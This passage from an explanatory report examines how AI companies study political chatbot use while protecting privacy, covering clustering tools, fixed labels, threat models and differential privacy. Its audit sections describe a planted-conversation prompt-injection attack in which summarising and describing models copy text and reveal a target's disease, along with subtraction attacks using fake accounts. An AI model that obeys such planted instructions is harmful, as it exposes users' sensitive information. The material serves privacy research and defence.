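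Data that fail a test are not automatically personal, because that also depends on who holds them. A researcher abroad may have no realistic way to identify the nurse, while her employer could do it in minutes. For data to count as anonymous, the risk of identification must be insignificant in practice, though it doesn't have to be zero. AI is making that standard harder to meet, and the EDPB says AI agents will probably reduce the time and cost of identifying people. Companies also need a legal basis to anonymise data, so an AI company must satisfy the rules on sensitive data before it turns political conversations into statistics.

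These rules could still change. The guidelines were open for comment until October 30, 2026 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026), and EU lawmakers are discussing the definition of personal data (SKW Schwarz, 2026).

The United States has no comparable general federal privacy law. Several states give extra protection to sensitive data, which typically includes health and religion but not political opinions. Much therefore depends on what users agreed to. In a privacy suit in August 2026, OpenAI argued that the plaintiff had accepted terms under which her prompts "may be disclosed to third parties", MediaPost reported in *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). Two other ChatGPT users have sued, alleging that workers at outside companies read millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers'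 Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

### Where dissent is dangerous

People in countries that punish dissent can lose their freedom if their queries are exposed. Politics makes up a slightly larger share of WildChat conversations from unfree countries than from free ones. European regulators generally assume that people obey the law, so they can count a legal ban on identifying someone as protection. Such a ban does little to protect a dissident whose own government wants to identify them. The EDPB notes that foreign intelligence agencies may not be bound by the laws that restrain domestic ones.

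Some people hide their identity by sending prompts through a service that removes their name and internet address. Pham and colleagues tested whether an AI company could still recognise them by comparing anonymous conversations with earlier ones from known users. With the standard they set for a match, the method correctly linked at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of people in a dataset of programming sessions, but for at most about 10% of WildChat users. Rewriting the prompts to disguise people's writing style made almost no difference.

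That method also wrongly matched 10% of people who were not known users. Suppose a government has earlier conversations from 1,000 known users and searches a service that they share with 10,000 strangers. It would recognise about 100 of the known users but also mistake about 1,000 strangers for people on its list. A careful investigator would check these matches before acting on them, but a government that punishes dissent might not. Inferences about personal traits can also be wrong in systematic ways. Zaman and Garimella's model misclassified nearly half of the women as men and placed many Pakistani users in the United States or Britain.

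Fear of exposure may also stop people from asking. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney reported in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the method, after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance in June 2013. People may react differently with AI assistants. A conversation reveals more than a page view, so they have more to lose, but many may not think about who can read what they write.

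Researchers could test this with the Rutgers panel, whose conversations run from July 2025 to June 2026. They could check whether its members asked fewer political questions after the November and January court orders drew publicity to the ChatGPT logs. If they did not, that would be weak evidence about everyone else, because people who volunteer their conversations for research are probably among the least worried about who reads them.

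## How can conversations be counted without anyone reading them?

An AI company can have a model read its users' conversations and give researchers only the totals, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. At Anthropic, a model writes short answers to questions about each conversation, and software groups similar answers. At OpenAI, a model gives each message a label from a fixed list. Researchers never see what people wrote, so it is hard for them to notice when the model has misunderstood it.

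### One conversation through Anthropic Insights

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool that Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's August 2026 appendix describes the same basic steps, though the company has probably since replaced the 2024 models.

Suppose the veterinary nurse brought Claude her speech against selling the park, along with her questions about being fired and her husband's residency application, and this time named the town and the park.

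The tool starts with a random sample, and how researchers draw it affects the results. Drawing conversations directly gives each one the same chance of selection, but drawing Claude's replies and then keeping one per conversation makes long conversations more likely to be included. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 conversations have one reply each, and 2.6% of those are political, while the other 100 have eleven replies each, and 12.4% of those are political. These percentages are roughly what Zu found in WildChat. Drawing conversations gives a political share of 3.6%, while drawing replies gives up to 8%. Tamkin and colleagues used both methods, but drew conversations directly for their general figures on Claude use.

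Researchers can then narrow the sample with a yes-or-no question. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations related to US politics, voting or democratic participation, "even if only loosely". A question this broad suits a search for misuse, but it would give a high estimate of how common political conversations are.

Next, Claude answers the researchers' questions about each conversation in the sample. Anthropic calls each question a facet. Some facets have a fixed list of answers. Others, such as the number of messages, don't need a model. For an open-ended facet, such as what the user wants overall, Claude writes one or two sentences. For the nurse's conversation, it might write that the user wants to "prepare a speech opposing a local government's plan to sell public land".

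The town and the park are missing because Claude's instructions for open-ended facets forbid personal details and all proper nouns. No separate step deletes private details from the conversation, so the tool relies on Claude to leave them out of the answer. In a 2024 test, private information appeared in about 10% of conversations and about 1.5% of the answers, so the later steps have to catch what remains.

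The answer also omits the nurse's job, her fear of being fired and her husband's application. When Tamkin and colleagues checked summaries of long conversations, they found that Claude sometimes skipped some of the user's requests, but tended to keep any that were more harmful. The omissions protect the nurse, but a researcher who wanted to know how many people fear retaliation for their politics would need a facet for that.

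The ban on proper nouns is a particular problem for political research because it removes the names of candidates and parties, so an open-ended facet can't reliably show which candidates people ask about. The 2024 instructions did not apply the ban to facets with fixed answers. A researcher could therefore list the candidates and have Claude choose among them, but this would miss anyone the researcher forgot to list.

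The tool then groups the answers by meaning. An embedding model turns each answer into 768 numbers, with similar numbers for answers that mean similar things. A method called k-means sorts them into k groups, or clusters. It picks k starting points, assigns each answer to the nearest one, moves each point to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle. The aim is to make this sum as small as possible:

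Σ ‖xᵢ − μᵢ‖²

Here xᵢ is the position of an answer and μᵢ is the centre of its group. The nurse's answer might be grouped with requests for help writing letters to councillors and comments for public hearings. A larger k gives narrower clusters. Anthropic doesn't publish the values it uses, because people running a network of fake accounts could use them to work out how much activity would go unnoticed.

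A model then writes a name and a two-sentence description for each cluster. In 2024, it read 50 answers from the cluster and 50 similar answers from outside it, so that the description would distinguish the cluster from its neighbours. The nurse's cluster might get the name "Prepare statements for local government meetings". If the cluster contained 400 conversations, the chance that the model read her answer would be only one in eight.

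The tool drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. The account minimum is needed because one campaigner could have 300 conversations about the same park. Anthropic merges some small clusters to reach the minimums, so a published cluster may combine council speeches with, say, letters to school boards.

Finally, a model rates each name and description for privacy, from 1 (could identify a person) to 5 (identifies nobody). The lowest acceptable rating is 3, which means the details narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people. A description that mentioned veterinary staff and named the town should fail. Under the model's instructions, a description of someone asking about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris gets a 5, because the names of famous politicians don't reveal who asked.

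If the sample had 250,000 conversations, the researcher would see the cluster's name, its description and a count of 400 conversations, or 0.16% of the sample. With a second facet, they might also see how many of the 400 users asked about legal risks, if that group was large enough. They would not see the nurse's conversation, Claude's answer about it or her account. Before Anthropic shares results with outside researchers, its staff also check every cluster by hand.

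The process is cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that it would cost $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, so a sample of 250,000 would have cost about $120 at 2024 prices.

### How accurate were the groups?

In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues tested the tool on 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, generated from a list of 20 topics. The tool put 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing, and accuracy was above 92% in every language. On a second set, about subjects such as extremism and conspiracy theories, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers attribute part of the drop to overlapping topics and to Claude's tendency to avoid writing realistic examples.

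An accuracy of 94% doesn't mean that every topic's share is nearly right. The test topics were about equally common, while elections are a tiny part of ordinary use. If the errors spread evenly across the other 19 topics, a topic with a true share of 0.5% would appear to have:

0.5% × 0.94 + 99.5% × 0.06 ÷ 19 ≈ 0.78%

In practice, most errors are probably mix-ups between similar topics, so the count for a rare topic could be further off if it resembles a common one and more accurate if it doesn't.

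The researchers had also given the tool the 20 correct topics and asked it only to match clusters to them. When it had to invent its own categories, the results for politics were worse. It put many conversations about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues", and many about books under a category for global issues in "politics, culture, and society". Using the second category to measure political interest would have counted many book discussions.

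People had to read some real conversations to check the tool's accuracy. Reviewers compared a small sample of 200 conversations with Claude's summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Anthropic's safety software had flagged half of those conversations as potentially harmful. Reviewers also checked 5,904 summaries against their clusters and found that about 3% didn't clearly belong.

### OpenAI's fixed labels

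For their 2025 study of ChatGPT, Chatterji and colleagues took one message from each of about 1.1 million sampled conversations. An internal tool called Privacy Filter removed personal details. A model then assigned each message labels from fixed lists, using up to ten earlier messages as context because a message such as "10 more" is unclear on its own. No researcher saw the messages, even in filtered form. To check the labels, the researchers compared the model's choices with human judgments on WildChat conversations.

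The label would depend on which of the nurse's messages the researchers sampled. Her request for a speech would probably count as writing, and her question about being fired as information or advice. None of the 24 topic categories is political, because they describe the kind of help people want. OpenAI could measure political use by having the model also label whether each message is political.

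A fixed label such as "writing" reveals less about a conversation than a written description, which could include the name of a town. But a fixed list can't show a subject that nobody thought to include. If people began asking about a new voting rule, Anthropic's clusters might show it, while OpenAI's labels would count the questions as requests for information.

The sample also left out people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, people who were not logged in, and deleted conversations. If people who worry about privacy ask more sensitive political questions, or delete them afterwards, a count of political questions based on this sample would miss some of them.

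Chatterji and colleagues also studied how people in different jobs used ChatGPT. They did this in a data clean room, a secure environment that combines two datasets without letting either owner see the other's records. An outside company gathered public information on the jobs and education of about 130,000 users. A committee of six co-authors, and then the outside company, had to approve each calculation. The clean room released results only for groups of at least 100 users. A result for 99 anaesthesiologists, for example, would have been withheld or merged into one for a broader group of medical professionals. The company deleted its data when the study ended.

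Political researchers could use a clean room to link conversations to voter registration records, which are public in much of the United States. With 130,000 users, they could compare members of the main parties overall, but not within most counties, because even if every user were American, the average county would have only about 42.

OpenAI now publishes regular statistics under the name Signals. The first version covered July 2024 to December 2025. It used 100,000 messages a month and gave the model the same instructions as in the 2025 study. OpenAI adds random noise to the counts, a method called differential privacy, and combines rare work activities into an "other" category. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) extends the figures to September 2026 and leaves out countries with too little data. OpenAI gives figures for areas within countries, such as US states, only "where privacy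 thresholds allow".

The first version of Signals kept the 2025 study's topics, so it has no figure for politics. Adding a political label would help with global trends, but much less with local ones. If 3.3% of a monthly sample of 100,000 messages were political, the same share as among WildChat's conversations, and a fifth of those came from the United States, there would be about 660 American political messages a month, or 13 per state. OpenAI would have to use a larger sample or combine many months to compare states.

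### What the Economic Index withholds

Anthropic's Economic Index breaks down its figures by country and state. This is a change from 2024, when Tamkin and colleagues wrote that their tool didn't support analysis by geography. Adding a location makes a topic more revealing, because a question about asylum is much easier to trace to a person in a small state than in the whole country. Anthropic therefore withholds a topic's figure for a state if it comes from too few people or conversations.

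Suppose the minimum is 50 conversations. If a state has 20,000 sampled conversations and 0.5% are political, that makes 100, so its figure appears. If another state has 5,000 and 0.9% are political, that makes only 45, so its figure doesn't appear, even though its political share is nearly twice as high. A missing figure, like those for the three states that Free Systems had to leave out, therefore doesn't mean that nobody there asked about politics.

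Readers can sometimes work out a withheld figure by elimination. In Anthropic's example, 70% of users in a cluster of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium. If the only other option is high, the remaining conversation must fall in that category. Anthropic doesn't treat this as a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person or small group. That seems reasonable for a topic as broad as politics, since learning that one more person in Ohio asked about it wouldn't identify anyone. The risk would be greater for a narrow topic in a small place.

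### What goes wrong when nobody reads

Claude's answers depend on how researchers word their questions, and the researchers can't read the conversations to check whether the wording worked. Anthropic's staff revise their questions many times over several weeks. Outside researchers in Anthropic's 2026 pilot tested theirs on WildChat, where they could read the conversations. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude data, because people use WildChat's chatbots more for casual and creative purposes. In one study, Anthropic withdrew all the results for one question because it strongly suspected that the wording had led Claude to answer incorrectly.

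A question that requires an answer is especially risky. In Anthropic's hypothetical example, a facet covers users' attitudes to running, and Claude might classify someone who asks for book recommendations as disliking running because reading is a stationary activity.

The same thing would happen with this political facet:

> What is the user's party leaning: Democratic or Republican?

The nurse never mentions a party. Claude might call her a Democrat because she wants to protect a park and has an immigrant husband, although plenty of Republicans could say the same. A better version would be:

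> Does the user say which US party they support? Choose Democratic, Republican, another party or not shown. Choose "not shown" unless the user states their support in their own words. Do not guess from the subject, the user's job or location, or the opinions in a text they want help with.

The last instruction matters because people often ask for help with texts that express someone else's views, such as a speech for an employer.

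Suppose a sample has 1,000 political conversations, and users reveal a party in 82 of them, split evenly. The real number would probably be lower, since Zu found an explicit stance of any kind in 8.2% of WildChat's political conversations. Suppose also that Claude, if forced to guess, calls 60% of the other users Democrats.

| Answer | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 592 | 41 |
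| Republican | 408 | 41 |
| Not shown | Not an option | 918 |

The first version suggests that Claude's political users lean clearly toward the Democrats. The second shows that most of them don't reveal a party and the rest are evenly split. It also requires no guesses about the political opinions of 918 people who never stated them.

The second version would still need checking. If Claude wrongly assigned a party to 5% of the 918, it would add 46 false answers to the 82 correct ones, so more than a third of the party labels would be wrong. Anthropic recommends a "nothing notable" or "n/a" option, or a separate classifier that first picks out the relevant conversations. It also warns that the 2024 accuracy figures apply only to the subject of a conversation. They don't show how well Claude can judge a user's emotions or identify their party.

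Cluster descriptions can also make conversations sound worse than they are. The 2024 instructions slightly favoured names that "clearly describe harmful behavior", because the tool was also meant to find misuse. Claude also tends to point out problems. Anthropic says that ordinary legal guidance may be described as "uncredentialed legal advice". A cluster of questions about protest permits and the risk of arrest could be named "Avoid legal consequences for disruptive protests", and someone who saw only the name might conclude that Claude's users were planning to break the law.

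Cluster sizes are also approximate. Anthropic notes that two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and that a small cluster may combine several activities. The tool also puts each conversation in only one cluster, although about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover more than one topic. A brief political question could therefore go uncounted, as it could under a main-topic rule.

Anthropic recommends using questions with fixed answers to measure how common something is, and clusters to learn what those conversations contain. This distinction matters most for rare requests, such as the few in Anthropic's pre-midterm sample that asked whom or what to vote for. The grouping software could easily put these in a larger cluster about comparing candidates, where nobody could count them separately. A yes-or-no question can count them separately, but with so few real cases, even a handful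 of wrong answers could distort the count.

### Who sees what

| Data | Company staff | Outside researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Insights, research | Descriptions and counts of groups | The same for approved studies, after staff review | Published findings and the pilot's group results |
| Anthropic Insights, safety | Results that authorised staff can trace to accounts | No access | Occasional summaries |
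| Economic Index | Group results before Anthropic withholds small figures | Same as the public | Shares by topic, place and month |
| OpenAI's 2025 study | Labels for individual messages, and job data for groups of at least 100 | Co-authors at universities worked with OpenAI | Results and most of the instructions to the model |
| Signals | Labels for individual messages | Same as the public | Shares and rankings with added noise |

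The promise that nobody reads conversations applies to research, but not to safety work. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, employees have no access to raw conversations when they use Clio for research. The company uses a different version to look for misuse, and a small number of authorised staff can link its results to accounts. That version has no minimum group size and no automated privacy check, because it is meant to find the accounts responsible.

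Anthropic staff also used the safety version before the 2024 US elections. They reviewed clusters of conversations about US politics, read a limited number of those conversations and removed some accounts. Tamkin and colleagues report that most of the election-related activity they removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material. Anthropic's rules prohibited this, along with attempts to influence government officials. Anthropic probably didn't have requests like the nurse's speech to the council in mind, but such a search could find them.

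OpenAI's researchers see no text, but their data is more detailed than the data Anthropic uses for research. Their 2025 dataset had a row for each message, and one sample included up to six messages from the same user. If OpenAI added a political label, its researchers could see that one unnamed user had sent three political messages. Researchers using the research version of Anthropic Insights would see only the size of the group. This extra detail in OpenAI's data would help show whether a few people account for most political use, but a leak could expose more about individuals.

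The public gets much less detail, but anyone can download, share and adapt the figures in *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) as long as they credit the source. For the 2025 study, OpenAI also released its model's labels for 100,000 public WildChat messages. Outsiders can compare those labels with what people wrote, but they can't do the same for the ChatGPT messages behind the study's results.

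## How well do these protections hold?

How well group results protect the people behind them depends on what an attacker already knows and how hard they will try. Anthropic has published its assumptions about both, and outside researchers have attacked its published results and a copy of its tool.

### What Anthropic tries to prevent

A threat model describes the attacks that a system should withstand. In August 2026, Anthropic published one for the Insights results it shares with outside researchers. It lists four harms:

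- Identity linkage: showing that a named person used Claude, or discussed something with it, such as their bankruptcy.
- Attribute disclosure: learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person, such as a serious illness, even if the data never state it.
- Small-group disclosure: learning something sensitive about the members of a recognisable group, such as a local congregation.
- Organisational disclosure: connecting an identifiable organisation with something it has not made public, such as a planned product.

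In political data, a party branch or a protest group in a small town could suffer the same harm as the congregation.

Anthropic bases its imagined attacker on the "motivated intruder", a standard from the UK's data protection regulator. The motivated intruder is a competent person who wants to identify someone and will use any public source to do it. Anthropic also assumes that the attacker has the best AI models available and knows how the tool works, what the researchers asked and how many conversations they sampled.

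The threat model does not count facts about large groups or findings that embarrass Anthropic as harms. If someone plants conversations to make a topic look more popular, Anthropic considers that a threat to the research rather than to privacy. Political researchers would still have to worry about it, because a campaign could gain from making its issue look popular.

The threat model also leaves out Anthropic's own use of the tool and the security of its servers. None of the protections in this section would help if a hacker stole the original conversations or a court ordered Anthropic to hand them over.

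### The Imperial College audit

Before publishing the results of its three pilot studies, Anthropic gave them to a privacy lab at Imperial College London to attack. The lab had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more. It could not identify any user or cause any of the four harms.

The lab did link one cluster to a popular open source project, because the cluster's description kept some of the software's distinctive wording. Anthropic didn't count this as a violation, since many unrelated people use the project and the link identified none of them. But it plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially, make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases, and try the lab's method on future releases. Similarly, if hundreds of people pasted in the same template letter from a political campaign, a reader might recognise the campaign from the cluster's description,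 but not the people who used the letter.

The audit is good evidence that a skilled team couldn't quickly find anyone in these results. But it doesn't show how many people a longer search would find, and because the results are now public, attackers can keep trying for years with better models. None of the studies was about politics. The lab worked from finished results, so it could not test what happens when an attacker adds conversations before the tool runs.

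### An attack with planted conversations

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested that attack on a copy of Anthropic's tool, run using the instructions published in 2024. Kairouz works at Google, a competitor of Anthropic, and helped develop a rival tool. The targets were 100 artificial conversations about medical problems. The attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, as well as which models the tool uses and its minimum group size, and wants to learn which of 47 diseases the person mentioned.

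Suppose the minimum group size is 50 conversations. The attacker submits 49 that resemble the target's, each containing instructions for the models that will process it, a technique called prompt injection. The instructions direct the model that summarises conversations to copy the planted text exactly, and the model that describes clusters to include the target's disease. If the target's conversation joins the 49, the group reaches 50 and the tool publishes it. Otherwise the group is too small to be published. The minimum size therefore helps the attacker, because a published group probably contains the target's conversation.

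When the tool used Claude models to analyse about 1,000 conversations, the attack found the right disease for 39% of targets, compared with 22% for a model that guessed from the known facts alone. The 39% includes the attacker's guesses when the attack failed. In a version without guessing, the attacker named a disease for only 17% of targets but was always right. With Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, the attacker named a disease for 65% and was almost always right.

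The attack worked much less often in larger samples. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it exposed 26% of targets in samples of 1,000 conversations, 8% in samples of 10,000 and 2% in samples of 100,000. Each of Anthropic's pilot studies used about 250,000 conversations, so the rate would probably be even lower there.

Annamalai and colleagues ran the tool's automated privacy check on 163 descriptions that had revealed a disease, and it flagged none of them. More than half got the best possible score, often because the checking model classed age, gender and illness as too common to identify anyone. A stranger could not identify a patient from those details, but someone who already knew the patient's age and symptoms could.

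This also casts doubt on Tamkin and colleagues' finding that only about 1.5% of Claude's summaries contained private information, because they measured this with the same kind of automated check. In the medical test, 49% of Claude's summaries included the disease. Ordinary conversations contain far fewer medical details, so this doesn't mean half of all summaries are unsafe. But the true rate depends heavily on what counts as private, and an automated check may use too narrow a definition.

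Human reviewers might miss the attack too. In a disguised version, the published description looked like an ordinary request for a paper on the link between covid-19 and a particular disease, and the attacker learned the target's disease from it. With Claude models, this worked for 25% of targets, nearly as often as the undisguised version.

### Is planting practical?

Anthropic considers an attack using planted conversations possible, but says the effort would be "far out of proportion to the reward". It reveals the sampling period only after a study, so attackers don't know when to plant conversations or what the researchers will ask. The planted conversations must then be randomly selected from a very large number of conversations, form a cluster and get past human reviewers.

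Random sampling is probably the biggest obstacle for an attacker. Suppose Anthropic samples one conversation in 100. The attacker would have to plant about 4,900 conversations to expect 49 in the sample, and would get exactly 49 only about 6% of the time. The target's conversation would have a 1% chance of being sampled. If the attack worked on 2% of the targets whose conversations were sampled, it would expose at most one target in 5,000. A government that targeted 5,000 known critics would have to plant about 24.5 million conversations, and might expose one critic.

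Annamalai and colleagues reply that malicious actors already send AI companies conversations on that scale. They also point out that outside researchers and people they know may learn a study's design in advance. Anthropic reviews each design and first runs it on WildChat, which should reveal a malicious question but would not reveal conversations that someone had planted on Claude.

Political studies are also easier to anticipate than most. Anthropic analysed election use before the 2024 presidential vote and again before the 2026 midterms, so an attacker could reasonably expect another study, with questions about voting, before the next presidential election. Keeping the timing and questions secret therefore protects political research less, although random sampling would still make the attack expensive and unreliable.

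### Why minimum group sizes are not a guarantee

An attacker doesn't always need to plant anything, because subtracting one published total from another can reveal a single person. Suppose a company withholds any figure below 50 and publishes two figures about the veterinary nurse's town from the same sample:

- 61 people asked about the sale of the park.
- 60 people asked about the sale of the park but not about immigration.

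Both figures are above the minimum, but the difference between them is one person who asked about both subjects. A neighbour who knows that the nurse opposes the sale and has a foreign husband could guess that this person is the nurse. The minimum fails because the company applies it to each figure separately, while readers can combine the figures.

Each of Anthropic's studies draws its own random sample, so subtracting one study's totals from another's would reveal little. Within a study, however, all the questions concern the same conversations. Anthropic withholds the counts for small overlaps between clusters, but acknowledges that readers can sometimes work them out.

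An attacker could make subtraction easier by planting conversations from fake accounts. If a company publishes results only for groups of at least 100 users, the attacker could create 99 of the accounts, subtract their contribution from the published result, and learn what the remaining person contributed. Annamalai and colleagues describe this risk for OpenAI's 2025 study but did not test it. For the part of that study that linked conversations to jobs, the attacker would also have needed to give the fake accounts convincing public job histories.

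Minimum cluster sizes can still help prevent accidental leaks. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) hid invented email addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers in 3,000 artificial conversations, then described clusters of these conversations by quoting examples from them. Of the 52 clusters that contained hidden identifiers, 50 leaked at least one. Requiring at least 25 conversations per cluster and applying a filter for identifiers stopped all the leaks, but reduced the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. The filter may explain most of the improvement, because Mehta designed it to recognise text like the hidden identifiers.

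### A mathematical limit on what results reveal

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change a published result. A company achieves this by adding random noise, for example by publishing a count of 1,277 when the true count is 1,275. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here x and x′ are datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. M is the method that produces the published results, and E is any set of possible results. The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much more likely a result can be with one dataset than with the other, so a smaller ε means stronger protection. δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails, and some methods set it to zero.

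Suppose the neighbour thinks there is a 10% chance that the nurse's conversation is in the data. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, the published results can't justify raising that estimate above about 23%. If ε is 0.04, the limit is about 10.4%. If ε is 25, the guarantee offers practically no protection, because it allows the odds to rise by a factor of e^25, or about 72 billion.

The guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows, even if they have planted conversations or get better AI models in the future. Subtracting one total from another doesn't defeat it either, because each total contains noise. But every new result from the same data uses up some of the protection. Two results with an ε of 1 each have a combined ε of up to 2, so companies have to set a total privacy budget.

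### Google's Urania

Urania is Google's differentially private alternative to Anthropic's tool. It also summarises conversations and groups them by meaning, but adds noise when it chooses the centre of each group. It then adds noise to the group sizes and drops small groups. A model picks up to five keywords, from a fixed list of about 200, for each conversation in a sample from each remaining group. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model describes the group using only the most common keywords. Because that second model never sees the conversations or their summaries, an instruction planted in a conversation can't make it copy from them.

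This protection can remove a lot of detail. Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified version of Anthropic's tool on public conversations from LMSYS-Chat. With the weakest protection they tested, Urania covered 72% of the topics the other tool found. With the strongest, it covered 8%, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Descriptions could also become useless. Urania put a question about whether the assistant spoke Russian under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

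Models that compared the two tools' summaries preferred Urania's 62% to 70% of the time. This isn't strong evidence that Urania's summaries are good, because both tools averaged below 1.4 when a model scored the summaries separately on a scale from 1 to 5.

Newer methods lose less information. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) starts from the questions that analysts want to answer, sorts conversations into detailed categories and publishes an artificial table with similar patterns. At an ε of 1, an AI agent using only the published results correctly answered 63% of factual questions about WildChat with SHIP and 6% with Urania. The test suits SHIP, because Urania is for exploring data without fixed questions. Weakening SHIP's protection to an ε of 10 didn't improve its accuracy, so the noise added for privacy was probably not the main source of its errors.

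Rare subjects remain a problem because noise can hide small categories. SHIP therefore has a model suggest likely categories from its general knowledge. That might work for common political issues, but the model may have no information about a new local ballot measure.

More data helps, because the noise needed for a count doesn't grow with the number of conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) used Urania on 2.1 million Gemini conversations about images and published roughly 800 clusters, some as specific as pictures of people in Brazil football shirts. The total ε was at most 0.04 for each conversation, so someone with 20 conversations would have a combined ε of at most 0.8, which is still fairly strong protection. Noise prevented precise comparisons of how people worded their prompts, but Google's study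 shows that researchers can report detailed subjects with strong protection if the sample is large enough.

### What noise would do to political figures

The shares that Anthropic published before the 2026 midterms can illustrate what researchers would lose under this protection. If they all applied to a base of 250,000 conversations, 14,375 (5.75%) would be political in the broad sense, 1,275 (0.51%) would be about elections or voting, and 25 (0.01%) would ask whom or what to vote for.

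A common method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero and makes large errors rare. The standard deviation of the noise is:

√2 × k ÷ ε

Here k is the most that one protected record or person can change the count. When ε is 1 and the company protects each conversation separately, k is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.4. If it protects all of a user's conversations together, with up to 20 per user, k is 20 and the standard deviation at the same ε is about 28.

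The counts also have sampling error, because another random sample would contain slightly different conversations. The table combines both kinds of error and gives one standard deviation as a percentage of the count.

| Subject | Count | Sampling error only | With noise to protect one conversation | With noise to protect a user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics in the broad sense | 14,375 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
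| Elections or voting | 1,275 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Whom or what to vote for | 25 | 20% | 21% | 115% |

The noise makes almost no difference to the two larger counts. The count of 25 already has a sampling error of about 5, so other samples would usually contain between 15 and 35 such conversations. Noise that protects one conversation adds little to that error, but noise that protects a user overwhelms the count and would make the published figure negative about one time in seven.

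State figures would have the same problem. If 1,275 election conversations were divided evenly among 50 states, each state would have about 25. The national share could still be reported, but it would be much harder to compare states with and without May primaries, as Free Systems did.

The table also assumes that the company uses the whole privacy budget on one count. A request for voting advice would be part of all three counts, so if the company published them together with a total ε of 1 and split the budget evenly, the noise in each would triple.

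Researchers could avoid much of this loss by keeping only one conversation per user. Noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 would then be enough to protect each user. Heavy users would count for less, but most people would appear only once anyway in a small sample from a service with many millions of users.

A larger sample would also help, although it would not correct wrong labels. In 25 million conversations, 0.01% is 2,500, and a standard deviation of 28 is only about 1% of that. Analyzing that many conversations would cost about $12,000 at 2024 prices.

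### Formal guarantees or tested safeguards?

The best argument for formal guarantees is that companies can't recall published data. A safeguard that stops today's attackers may fail against better models or against someone with information nobody anticipated. Differential privacy doesn't require predicting either, which matters especially when exposure could put a dissident in prison.

But a formal guarantee can be too weak to matter. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked a version of Urania with an ε of 25, 48% of the diseases the attacker named were correct with Claude models, compared with 100% for Anthropic's tool. With an ε of 50, 65% were correct with Claude models and 100% with Qwen. A guarantee that covers single conversations can also leave a person with hundreds of them exposed. And outsiders usually have to trust that the company added the noise correctly.

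Tested safeguards keep more of the detail that makes open-ended analysis useful, while Urania could miss a new subject that was rare or had no matching keyword. Nobody has publicly shown that an attacker can extract a real user's information from Anthropic's published clusters, and the attack on the copy rarely worked in large samples. But testers have to repeat their work for new kinds of data and better attackers. Anthropic says that protecting privacy and the researchers' independence made its pilot slow and expensive to run, which will make it hard to expand.

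There is a strong case for adding noise to national political counts because it barely reduces their accuracy. OpenAI already does this in Signals. Counts for small places or groups lose more accuracy and are also the most likely to expose people, so companies should withhold them until they have enough data.

Choosing between formal methods and tested safeguards is harder for written descriptions, where formal methods can lose the subjects researchers hoped to discover. Tested safeguards seem reasonable for large, broad groups, but the tests should include planted conversations. Anthropic could let an outside lab add conversations from invented people to a real sample, along with conversations meant to expose those people. The lab would then check whether any invented details appear in the results. This would test the attack under realistic conditions without endangering a real user.

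## How can researchers outside the companies study political use?

Anthropic and OpenAI decide which questions to study with their privacy-preserving tools. Outside researchers can collect conversations from people who agree to share them, build their own assistant, or ask a company to run a study for them. They can also buy data from marketing firms, and in Europe they may soon have a legal right to some data. The table compares these routes with the public corpora that Zu used.

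| Route | What users agreed to | Whose use it covers | Detail | Who controls the study | Main privacy risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company-run access | The company's terms | One company's users | Groups and counts | Researchers choose questions, company approves them | Small groups |
| Public corpora | Publication, or a public share link | Users of a few services | Full text | Researchers | Anyone can search for identities |
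| Panels and donated histories | Sharing with researchers | Volunteers | Full text, often with survey answers | Researchers | A leak of whole histories |
| Researcher-run assistants | Taking part in a study | Participants | Full text and control of the assistant | Researchers | Staff may read some conversations |
| Commercial panels | Often unclear | People with certain apps or browser extensions | Up to full text | Vendor and clients | Resale |
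| EU legal access | No separate agreement to the study | ChatGPT search in the EU, from 2027 | Depends on the request | Researchers, if a regulator approves | Depends on the data |

### Asking the company to run the study

Anthropic believes its 2026 pilot was the first time outsiders had run public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data. A Stanford lab studied how people divide work with Claude, an Oxford lab studied how people feel while using it, and METR is estimating how much time coding agents save. Anthropic chose the three groups for their expertise and because it knew them and trusted them to cope with a rough first version. That was reasonable for a pilot, but it would be a poor way to choose researchers to study whether Claude treats political parties equally, since Anthropic has a stake in the answer.

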